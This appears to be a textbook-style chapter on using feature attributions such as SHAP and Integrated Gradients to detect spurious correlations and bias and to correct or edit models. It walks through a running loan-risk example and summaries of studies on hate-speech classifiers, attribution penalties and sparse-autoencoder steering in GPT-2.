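To find an unknown signal, a person has to look at a record that contains it and explain the class that the signal favours. If a fifth of horse photographs have a tag, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. But if a faulty code affects 2% of a lender's applicants, a person would need to inspect 149 random explanations for a 95% chance of seeing one affected case. Someone who already suspects the code can go straight to the records that contain it.

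The person also has to recognise the fault. A tag is easy to recognise because it is a separate object that obviously has nothing to do with a dog's breed. If a heat map highlights a blurred background, the viewer may think the model relies on grass, colour or nothing in particular, rather than on the blur. Someone who suspects the blur matters can test this by blurring other pictures, even if the heat map doesn't help.

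*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explainer detect them. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of faulty and normal models. A clear difference would show that an explanation contains information about the fault, but not that a person with only the faulty model would notice the fault.

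### Bias in hate-speech classifiers

If researchers already suspect that a model relies on certain features, they can use software to check the attributions without anyone looking at them. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* to study bias in models that classify online comments as toxic or not. They tested five language models, including BERT and Qwen3-4B, with 16 variants of attribution. The suspect features were words for groups defined by race, gender or religion, which they listed in advance.

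They measured the bias in a single prediction by replacing the words for one group with those for another:

$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \Bigl|\,f(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{g'} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Here $f$ is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for the original comment $x$, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment with the group changed to $g'$. If a model gives a comment about Black people a 90% probability of being toxic and the same comment about white people 70%, its unfairness is 20 percentage points.

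For each comment, they also recorded the largest absolute attribution of any group word. An attribution method is useful for detection if this number is high when unfairness is high. The table shows the correlation between the two for race, along with each method's comprehensiveness, one of the removal scores for faithfulness:

| Attribution | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B |
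|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 4.50 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 4.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 10.68 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | Not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Gradient methods return many numbers for each word. "Length" combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and "mean" averages them. Positive and negative numbers can cancel in a mean but not in a length. DecompX splits a transformer's output among the input words layer by layer.

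Several methods detected biased predictions well in BERT, but the correlations were much lower for Qwen3-4B. Occlusion may have an advantage because it deletes the same words that the unfairness measure replaces. KernelSHAP did poorly, probably in part because of sampling error. It took less than half as long as occlusion, which runs the model once per word, so it may have run the model fewer times than the comment had words.

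Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would be useful for detecting bias. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness for BERT but only a moderate correlation with unfairness. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation but almost the lowest comprehensiveness. Absolute values rank words that raise the output alongside words that lower it, so removing the top words has little overall effect. But detecting bias only requires knowing that a group word has a large effect in either direction. Comprehensiveness also depends on how the method ranks the other words in the comment, which doesn't affect detection.

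If the relevant words are known, replacing them and rerunning the model tests for bias more directly than any attribution. Attributions may be more useful when the list of words is incomplete. Wang and colleagues repeated the gender test using attributions for only a few pronouns, while still measuring unfairness with 222 words per gender, and the results hardly changed. Attributions also did better than asking a language model to judge bias. When Qwen3-4B reviewed 4,000 of its own predictions, it called only 86 biased, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest.

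In a small test, annotators saw explanations for 48 comments and rated how much each prediction relied on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 for unsigned occlusion, 0.25 for KernelSHAP and 0.12 for a gradient method that they rated the easiest to interpret. The sample is too small to rank the methods with confidence, but it gives no evidence that explanations people find clear help them detect bias.

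### Choosing and training fairer models

Wang and colleagues next tested whether attributions could identify the fairest of several models. For each model, they averaged the absolute attributions of the group words over 200 or 500 validation comments and used this average to predict the model's average unfairness on the test data. No attribution method did this reliably. Measuring unfairness directly on the validation comments did better overall and ranked the versions of each larger language model perfectly.

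Attributions can work within one model but fail when used to compare models, because their scale can differ between models. Suppose replacing a word has an effect of 2 points in one model and 4 points in another. If the first model's attributions are twice the effect and the second's are half of it, the attributions are 4 and 2, and the second model looks fairer even though it is less fair. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that methods for reducing bias can also change how attributions behave.

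Attributions were more useful during training. Wang and colleagues added an attribution penalty, a training term that punishes the model for giving weight to the group words:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, the second is the average attribution of the group words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose $\alpha$ based on the balance between accuracy and fairness on validation data. They did not use KernelSHAP, because its attributions are hard to differentiate and training requires gradients.

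The results for race bias in BERT with a penalty on Integrated Gradients were mixed. Each row uses the models that Wang and colleagues selected for that measure:

| Measure, in percentage points | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in false-negative rates between groups | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Average unfairness of single predictions | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Difference in accuracy between groups | 1.6 | 3.3 |
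| Difference in false-positive rates between groups | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The penalty greatly reduced the difference in how often the model missed toxic comments about each group, and this was the most consistent benefit across attribution methods and types of bias. However, two other differences increased, and overall accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 78.0% and 78.6%.

Such a penalty could also hide bias by lowering the attributions without changing the predictions. Wang and colleagues checked for this by repeating the detection test on the penalised models. Attention weights became much less useful for detecting bias, especially after training with an attention-based penalty, but occlusion and most of the methods based on length still detected biased predictions. A developer who trains with one attribution method should therefore check the result with another method or by replacing the words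 directly.

### Whether people make better decisions

Even if attributions contain useful information, reviewers may not act on it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in their case-review study, using five datasets on loans, income, maternal health and card fraud. Most participants were not professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and decided whether the case was risky. Most also saw a chart of the four largest attributions, with short written reasons, while control cases had no explanation.

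The table shows the odds of a correct decision and of greater confidence, relative to cases without an explanation:

| Value function | Odds of a correct decision | Odds of greater confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual records | 1.02 | 1.55 |
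| Records with selected model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 |

Explanations might still improve accuracy modestly, although the study found no reliable gain. For the product-of-marginals version, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so reviewers who were right 80% of the time without an explanation could be right 76% to 87% of the time with one. The increase in confidence is clearer, especially for the mean baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this increase as a risk of automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's advice.

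Participants judged individual cases rather than looking for faults in the model, so the study is only indirect evidence about fault-finding. Their decisions were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth. The analysis estimates one average effect for each explanation, so it can't show whether explanations helped more in those cases.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to usefulness, as in the hate-speech study. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and reviewers were less confident when attributions were concentrated on fewer features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues add that researchers rarely check such scores against how people behave in realistic conditions.

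A lender can extend the dry run with a planted feature to include the people who will use the attributions. Some reviewers would get a faulty model and others a sound one, with no hint about the fault, and only half of each group would see attributions. If reviewers with attributions don't reject the faulty model more often than those without, or if they also reject the sound one, the lender needs another way to find faults.

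## Correcting a model by retraining it

Once a test with changed inputs has confirmed a fault, the lender can retrain the model to stop using the feature responsible. The simplest way is to delete the feature. Penalising its attribution during training takes more work, and changing the training data usually takes the most.

### Deleting the feature

Suppose a regulator forbids lenders to use past missed payments. The lender deletes the column and retrains. Postcode equals missed payment in every record, so training arrives at

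$$f(h,p) = 10 + 20p + 10h + 20ph$$

This is the postcode model from the earlier comparison of retrained models. Its predictions on the records are unchanged, and the applicant's 16 points for the missed payment have moved to his postcode. The postcode has become a proxy, a feature that carries another feature's information.

The new model can also be worse than the old one. If someone with high debt and no missed payments moves to postcode 1, the old model predicts a risk of 20 and the new one predicts 60. Nobody like that appears in the records, so a test on the records would not reveal the problem.

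If the lender deletes the postcode too, only debt remains. The best prediction is then the average risk of people with the same debt, which is 52 for high debt and 14 for low debt. This gap of 38 points is larger than the effect of debt in the original model, which was 10 points without a missed payment and 30 with one. The gap is larger because 80% of people with high debt have also missed a payment, so debt now partly indicates missed payments. Someone with high debt but no missed payment gets a risk of 52 instead of 20.

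Before deleting an unwanted feature, the lender can check for proxies by training a model to predict that feature from the remaining ones. In the loan data, postcode correctly predicts whether a payment is missed for everyone, and debt does so for 80%. Deletion works well for a feature that nothing else predicts, such as the planted branch code in the dry run. Deletion is harder to apply to photographs because they have no column for "background".

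### Penalising the attribution

An attribution penalty leaves the feature in the data and discourages the model from using it. Andrew Ross and co-authors introduced the best-known version in 2017 under the name "right for the right reasons". Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write its loss for one training record as

$$L = \ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert a \odot \nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

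The first term is the usual error between the prediction $f(x)$ and the label $y$. In the second term, an annotator supplies the mask $a$, which is 1 for each irrelevant feature and 0 for each relevant one. The operation $\odot$ multiplies the mask and the gradient entry by entry, so the term sums the squared slopes of the output with respect to the irrelevant features only. The third term keeps the model's weights $\theta$ small. $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the last two terms.

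Suppose the mask marks the postcode as irrelevant. The first term is the same whether the model uses the missed payment or the postcode, because both fit the records equally well. The third term is smaller when the weight is split between them, since $10^2 + 10^2$ is less than $20^2 + 0^2$. The second term is zero if all the weight is on the missed payment, so a strong enough penalty moves it there. The mask provides information that the records lack. But if the annotator marks the missed payment as irrelevant and forgets the postcode, the penalty moves the weight to the postcode, with the same result as deletion.

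Later methods mostly kept this form and changed the attribution method. In 2020, Laura Rieger and co-authors used contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of chosen features as the signal passes through a network. Patrick Schramowski and co-authors used LIME the same year. A method from 2021 used influence functions, which estimate how individual training records affect a model. In 2023, Juyeon Heo and co-authors instead penalised changes in the model's output when the irrelevant features vary.

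### Better heat maps with the same behaviour

The 2017 penalty measures slopes only at the training records. A flexible model can be flat at those points and still use the feature. To see how, treat the postcode as a continuous number and replace $p$ in the formula above with $s(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. This curve equals $p$ at 0 and at 1, but its slope is zero at both. All three models below fit the records perfectly:

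| Model | Slope in postcode for the applicant | Change in his risk if postcode becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses missed payment | 0 | 0 |
| Uses postcode through $p$ | 40 | −40 |
| Uses postcode through $s(p)$ | 0 | −40 |

The third model's penalty is zero, and a gradient heat map would show no attribution for the postcode. But the model behaves the same as the second one.

A penalty can also lower the unwanted attributions by making the model less sensitive to everything. Ghitu and colleagues measured how much each model's gradients could vary in the irrelevant regions of an image compared with the relevant ones. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the 2017 penalty had the best ratio of the eight training methods tested. But its accuracy, averaged over groups of images, was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training. They explain that the penalised model had become insensitive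 to the lesions as well as to the irrelevant regions.

The hate-speech classifiers were a milder case, in which an attribution penalty narrowed one difference between groups but widened two others.

### A penalty on nearby inputs

To deal with slopes that are small only at the training records, Ghitu and colleagues replace the second term of the loss with

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert \le \varepsilon} \bigl\lVert a \odot \nabla_x f(x + a \odot \xi)\bigr\rVert$$

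Here $\xi$ is a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to the irrelevant features, and the penalty depends on the steepest slope within that range. For the model with $s(p)$, the steepest slope within 0.1 of the applicant's postcode is 21.6, and within 0.5 it is 60, so the penalty is no longer zero. If the slope is at most $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, changing the postcode by $\varepsilon$ can change the risk by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. This bound covers a move from postcode 1 to postcode 0 only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.

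Finding the exact maximum is intractable for complex networks, so the method has three approximate versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 follows gradients to find a bad change. Cert-R4 passes whole intervals of inputs through the network to get an upper limit on the maximum. The paper's formulas for these versions measure how far the slope departs from its value at the record. A linear model has a constant slope, so these formulas alone would not penalise it, however much it relied on the postcode. The training code presumably also penalises the slope at the record itself.

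The experiments used six datasets. Decoy MNIST (handwritten digits), Decoy DERM (skin images) and Decoy IMDB (film reviews) had an artificial cue. The other three were ISIC, plant photographs and Salient ImageNet. The baselines were ordinary training, the 2017 penalty, a version of it with smoothed gradients, Heo's method, and Heo's method combined with the 2017 penalty. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. That subgroup often lacks the spurious cue.

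| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| 2017 penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Heo's method with 2017 penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

On film reviews, worst-group accuracy rose from 0.1% with ordinary training to 64.7% with the 2017 penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4. The paper has no Cert-R4 results for film reviews or Salient ImageNet.

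Ghitu and colleagues claim that their approach consistently makes 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. Their average accuracies support this on four of the five datasets with group results, where the best of the three versions makes 25% to 55% fewer errors than the best baseline. On ISIC the reduction is only 8%. Choosing the best version after seeing the test results also inflates these reductions. Some results were unstable too. Rand-R4's worst-group accuracy on plants had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between runs.

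They also tested what happens when some masks are missing, since masks take time to draw. On Decoy MNIST, the 2017 penalty and Heo's method got worse quickly as masks became scarcer, while Cert-R4 hardly changed until there were none. They report that masks for 20% of the training examples can be enough. After also testing corrupted masks, they conclude that annotation quality matters more than quantity. A limited budget is therefore better spent on marking fewer images carefully.

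### Changing the training data

The missed payment and the postcode never differ in the loan records, so the lender can't tell from these records which one matters. Records in which the two differ would make this clear without a penalty. The lender can give such records more weight in training if a few exist, and otherwise has to collect or create some.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared five correction methods under difficult conditions. They divided the images into four groups by class label and by whether a spurious feature was present. For most tests they had 800 training images, with eight in the smallest group, and 200 validation images, with two in the smallest group.

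| Method | How it corrects the model | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Yes |
| Group DRO | Retrains all layers, giving more weight to groups with high error | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Removes an internal direction that represents the spurious feature, then fine-tunes | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the output's slope along that direction | Yes |
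| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds altered images with labels from a teacher | No |

RR-ClArC applies the idea of the 2017 penalty inside the network. If $z$ is the vector of activations in a layer and $v$ is the direction in which they change when the spurious feature is present, the penalty is $(\nabla_z f(z) \cdot v)^2$. This penalty suits features such as a colour cast, which no mask over pixels can isolate.

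CFKD changes each image just enough to change the model's decision. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. In the loan example, suppose the model uses the postcode, and CFKD turns an applicant's refusal into an approval by changing only his postcode. A loan officer, acting as the teacher, would still refuse him. CFKD adds the altered record to the training data with the label "refuse", so the data now include someone who missed a payment but has a postcode that led the model to approve him. Group DRO and DFR could not do this because they need real examples from every group.

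None of the five methods uses SHAP. Only RR-ClArC trains on an attribution, and it is for a direction in the model's internal activations rather than an input feature. Delzer and Bender's only other use of attributions was to generate group labels automatically with SpRAy, the clustering method from the previous section.

They tested the methods on five tasks:

- **Squares:** judging the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the spurious feature.
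- **Smiling:** recognising smiles, with the opacity of a watermark as the spurious feature.
- **Blond:** recognising blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature.
- **Camelyon17:** finding cancer in tissue, with the hospital's typical colour cast as the spurious feature.
- **Follicles:** judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the spurious feature.

All except Follicles had two versions. In version A, the spurious feature matched the class for 98% of images in both classes. In version B, it was evenly split in one class and had the same value for 98% of the other. These are the worst-group accuracies with correct group labels, in percent:

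| Task | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Squares A | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares B | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling A | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond A | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
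| Blond B | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17 A | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17 B | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. The difference is clearest in accuracy averaged over the four groups. Its mean across tasks was 64.7% without correction, 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. On the worst group, P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO overall, and CFKD did worse than no correction on Camelyon17 B.

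The test conditions probably helped CFKD. Its teacher, a second network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert and gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. DFR works best with images kept out of the original training, but here it had to reuse 32 training images. The model had already fitted most of them perfectly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of all five methods. Delzer and Bender corrected only one trained network per task, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

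### When nobody has labelled the groups

Four of the five methods depend on group labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender got usable labels from SpRAy for only five of the nine task versions. The labels were almost perfect for Squares. For Smiling A, SpRAy put 30 images in the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. In Blond, the clusters often reflected the colour of the background instead of gender. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that ran across some of them.

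The labelling wasn't fully automatic either. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the images on two-dimensional maps and outlined the clusters by hand. They already knew which feature to look for, but a developer trying to find an unknown fault would not.

Poor labels made some methods less accurate. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on Smiling A fell from 32.6% to 12.6%. On Follicles, its average group accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. But Group DRO improved from 4.8% to 40.8% on Smiling A even with less accurate labels. Delzer and Bender attribute such changes largely to the validation data.

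With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time in that group has a 25% chance of scoring 100%, so a search over 20 such models would produce about five with a perfect score. On Follicles, the P-ClArC model chosen using the validation data had an average group accuracy of 76.6%, while a version that differed in one setting would have reached 81.1%. A developer needs 64 images from a group to measure an accuracy of about 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

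### How training rebuilds a penalised feature

Another weakness of penalizing internal directions is that training can move the feature to another direction. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observed this in a network that classifies birds as land birds or water birds. All 2,066 training photographs showed land birds on land and water birds on water. The researchers found the background's direction by placing each of 64 birds on both kinds of background and averaging the change in the network's activations.

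A simplified loan model shows how the feature can return. Suppose the model has no missed-payment column and no interaction, and passes its inputs through two internal units, $u_1 = p$ and $u_2 = h$. Its output is $10 + 20u_1 + 10u_2$. A penalty on the first unit reduces its weight from 20 to 0. If training then changes the second unit to $u_2 = h + 2p$, the output is

$$10 + 10u_2 = 10 + 10h + 20p$$

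The model makes the same predictions as before, but the attribution along the penalised direction is zero.

Fel and colleagues derive the speed of this process for a two-layer linear model. They treat the limiting case of a very strong penalty, in which a projection $P$ blocks the original direction completely:

$$\frac{dW_p}{dt} = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,p]$$

$W_p$ holds the weights that carry the postcode into the internal layer, $w$ holds the output weights, and $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. In the example, $w = (20, 10)$ and $Pw = (0, 10)$, so only the postcode's weight into the second unit can grow. This weight starts growing at once because blocking the postcode leaves errors correlated with the postcode. It stops growing when that correlation is gone, which can also happen if the model learns to use another feature that predicts the label equally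 well.

In the bird network, the bird itself was such a feature. When the penalised direction was kept fixed, the background feature moved to a new direction, but worst-group accuracy still rose. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps during training raised worst-group accuracy further, from about 85% to 95%. In the main tests, on the network's last layer, training with the penalties gave worst-group accuracy of 93% to 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

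When the method removes the direction entirely instead of penalising it, frequent updates can lead the network to encode the feature nonlinearly. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues recomputed and removed the direction every ten steps or fewer. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read a feature from the activations, then found almost no trace of the feature. But the network's accuracy was still 80%, close to the 80.6% possible with the feature and well above the 65.2% possible without it. The network had combined the unwanted feature with the others in a nonlinear code, which a separate small neural network could read almost perfectly.

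The choice of which attribution to penalize also affects whether the network retains a feature. Gradient times input is zero if the output ignores the feature or if the layer no longer contains it. In the bird experiments, penalizing gradient times input led the network to erase the background from its last layer, whereas penalizing the plain gradient left the background readable from that layer. Both penalties corrected the classifications, but erasing a feature could be a drawback if another part of the system needs it.

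These penalties can help when nobody has named the spurious feature in advance. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays in which all patients with the condition, and no others, had a chest drain. A language model picked out the image network's internal features that seemed unrelated to the disease. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several penalties based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded the balanced result. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

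### Testing the corrected model

Developers can't tell from ordinary validation accuracy whether a model needs correcting or whether a correction has worked. The uncorrected model for Camelyon17 A was right on 99% of validation images, because they contained the same spurious feature as the training images. On the balanced test data, its accuracy in the worst group was 9.2%. Developers also can't judge a correction by the attribution they penalised, because training reduces that attribution whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

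A sounder test uses held-out data and measures behaviour:

1. Before retraining, set aside records in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. Use some to choose the strength of the penalty and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Compare accuracy in every group before and after the correction. An average can hide a loss, as when DFR raised average group accuracy on Blond A from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered the worst group's from 38.2% to 35.8%.
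3. Change only the spurious feature in held-out records and measure how much the output moves. Use realistic changes, such as replacing one postcode with another.
4. Change a relevant feature as well. If the output hardly responds, the penalty may have made the model insensitive to everything.
5. Repeat the changes with likely proxies, one at a time and together.
6. Retrain with several random seeds and report the spread.

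If the lender has no records in which the missed payment and the postcode differ, it can still run the third step by editing the postcode, because that test needs no repayment outcomes. To measure worst-group accuracy, it would have to find real applicants from a postcode where the pattern doesn't hold and wait to see whether they repay.

Worst-group accuracy tests for reliance only on the features that define the groups. In Camelyon17, the groups were based on the hospital but not on the black bar that SpRAy found. A corrected model could be equally accurate for both hospitals and still rely on the bar. The developer would have to add or remove bars in held-out images to find out.

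## Editing a trained model where attributions point

A developer who no longer has the training data, or can't afford to retrain, can try model editing, which directly changes some of a trained model's weights or internal activations. The developer has to choose which ones to change, and input attributions don't determine that choice because many different sets of weights can produce the same predictions.

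The simplified loan formula from the previous section, $10 + 20p + 10h$, shows the problem. It uses the postcode in place of the missed payment and has no interaction. One network computes it with a separate unit for each input. Another mixes the inputs:

$$u_1 = p + h, \qquad u_2 = p, \qquad f = 10 + 10u_1 + 10u_2$$

Both networks predict the same risk for everyone, so with an all-zero baseline SHAP gives the applicant's postcode 20 points and his debt 10 in both. In the first network, setting the postcode unit's output weight to zero removes the postcode's effect. In the second, setting any single weight to zero leaves at least half of that effect, although other changes to a single weight remove all of it:

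| Change to the second network | New formula |
|---|---|
| Set the first unit's output weight to 0 | $10 + 10p$ |
| Set the second unit's output weight to 0 | $10 + 10p + 10h$ |
| Set the second unit's output weight to −10 | $10 + 10h$ |
| Set the postcode's weight into the first unit to −1 | $10 + 10h$ |

An attribution for the units would give the first one 20 points and the second one 10. Yet of the two units' output weights, only the second's can be changed to remove the postcode's effect and keep that of debt. Like deleting a column, these edits have the drawback that they don't make the model use missed payments.

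### Internal features, ablation and steering

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) uses the term component attribution for methods that score parts of a network, such as neurons or layers. Most of these techniques were already used to score inputs. Neuron Shapley computes Shapley values with neurons as the players. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from a run on another input and measures the change in output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate that change for all components together, with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

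A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Each number measures how strongly one learned internal feature is present, and researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as praise. The autoencoder can also turn the list back into activations, with some error.

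This lets researchers test an internal feature by setting it to zero (ablation) or adding a fixed amount to it (steering). They then convert the list back into activations and let the model finish its run. The change in the model's output shows what the feature does.

### SHAP values compared with steering effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP values for internal features predict such changes. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative:

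1. They ran each sentence through GPT-2 and used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations of layer 7 at the last token into 32,768 internal features.
2. They trained two probes to predict a review's sentiment from these features. A logistic regression was right on 76% of validation sentences and a small neural network on 74%.
3. They computed SHAP values for the probes with 100 background sentences and averaged them over 2,000 other sentences.
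4. They steered GPT-2 with each of 116 features in turn and measured how far its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. These were the features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences.

The table shows the rank correlations between attributions and steering effects. The first column of numbers ignores signs, and the second takes them into account.

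| Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times distance from baseline, neural probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP tracked the size of the effects weakly and their direction not at all. For the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was again no proof of faithfulness. (For the linear probe, the three methods are algebraically identical.)

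The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. With a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its mean in the explained sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. Similarly, in the loan records, the missed payment's marginal SHAP values average exactly zero when every record is explained against all the others. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem, which probably explains why they did track direction.

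SHAP values for single sentences correlated somewhat better with the direction of the effect than averaged values did. Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features in 100 sentences and looked only at those active in each sentence. The correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values. The averaged values were as good as the single-sentence values on the size of the effect with the linear probe, and clearly better with the neural probe.

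Four of the five correlations above 0.19 in the table remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering analysis on ten random sets of 20 features, no result was significant after the correction. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because with 20 features a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be significant even without the correction. The average correlation for SHAP on the linear probe across the ten sets was again 0.26.

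#### A probe is not the model

The low correlations could occur even if the SHAP values are accurate, because those values explain the probe and the steering effects come from GPT-2. The probe may rely on an internal feature that carries sentiment but that GPT-2 doesn't use when predicting "wonderful" or "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately compared the two because people who interpret internal features want to learn about the language model. Measuring each ablation's effect on the probe as well would show how much of the mismatch comes from SHAP and how much from the probe.

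They also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. In 100 pairs they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, and in others they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the internal features that the edit changed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP values for single sentences scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions.

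Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads a small change over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because the added clause always came at the end, next to the token whose activations they read, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

The study covers one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, so we can't assume the same correlations would appear in a larger model. Its results are still a reason to run the intervention before editing anything.

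### Using attribution to choose a layer

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which attribution did help choose where to edit a model. The study used Integrated Gradients, not SHAP, on image classifiers.

Their edits treat a layer as a memory. The layer's weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming activation $k$, the key, into an outgoing activation $Wk$, the value. Suppose an image contains a misleading logo and produces the key $k^*$. The edit changes the weights so that this key produces the value that the same image would produce without the logo:

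$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and $\Lambda$ is a vector found by computer search. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$. If that number is zero, the output for $k$ stays the same, which is how the method protects the rest of the model's behaviour. The edit is called rank-one because the added matrix is the product of two vectors.

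The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Take an image with the misleading cue and make a cleaned copy.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients along the line from the first image to the second, once for the activations of each layer. In every layer the attributions add up to the same change in output, so the layers are comparable.
3. Multiply each layer's attributions by the direction $C^{-1}k^*$ in which the edit can act, and choose the layer with the largest result.
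4. Edit that layer.
5. Measure the remaining gap between the two images and the loss of overall accuracy. Go back to step 2 until the gap is small enough or the loss reaches a limit set in advance.

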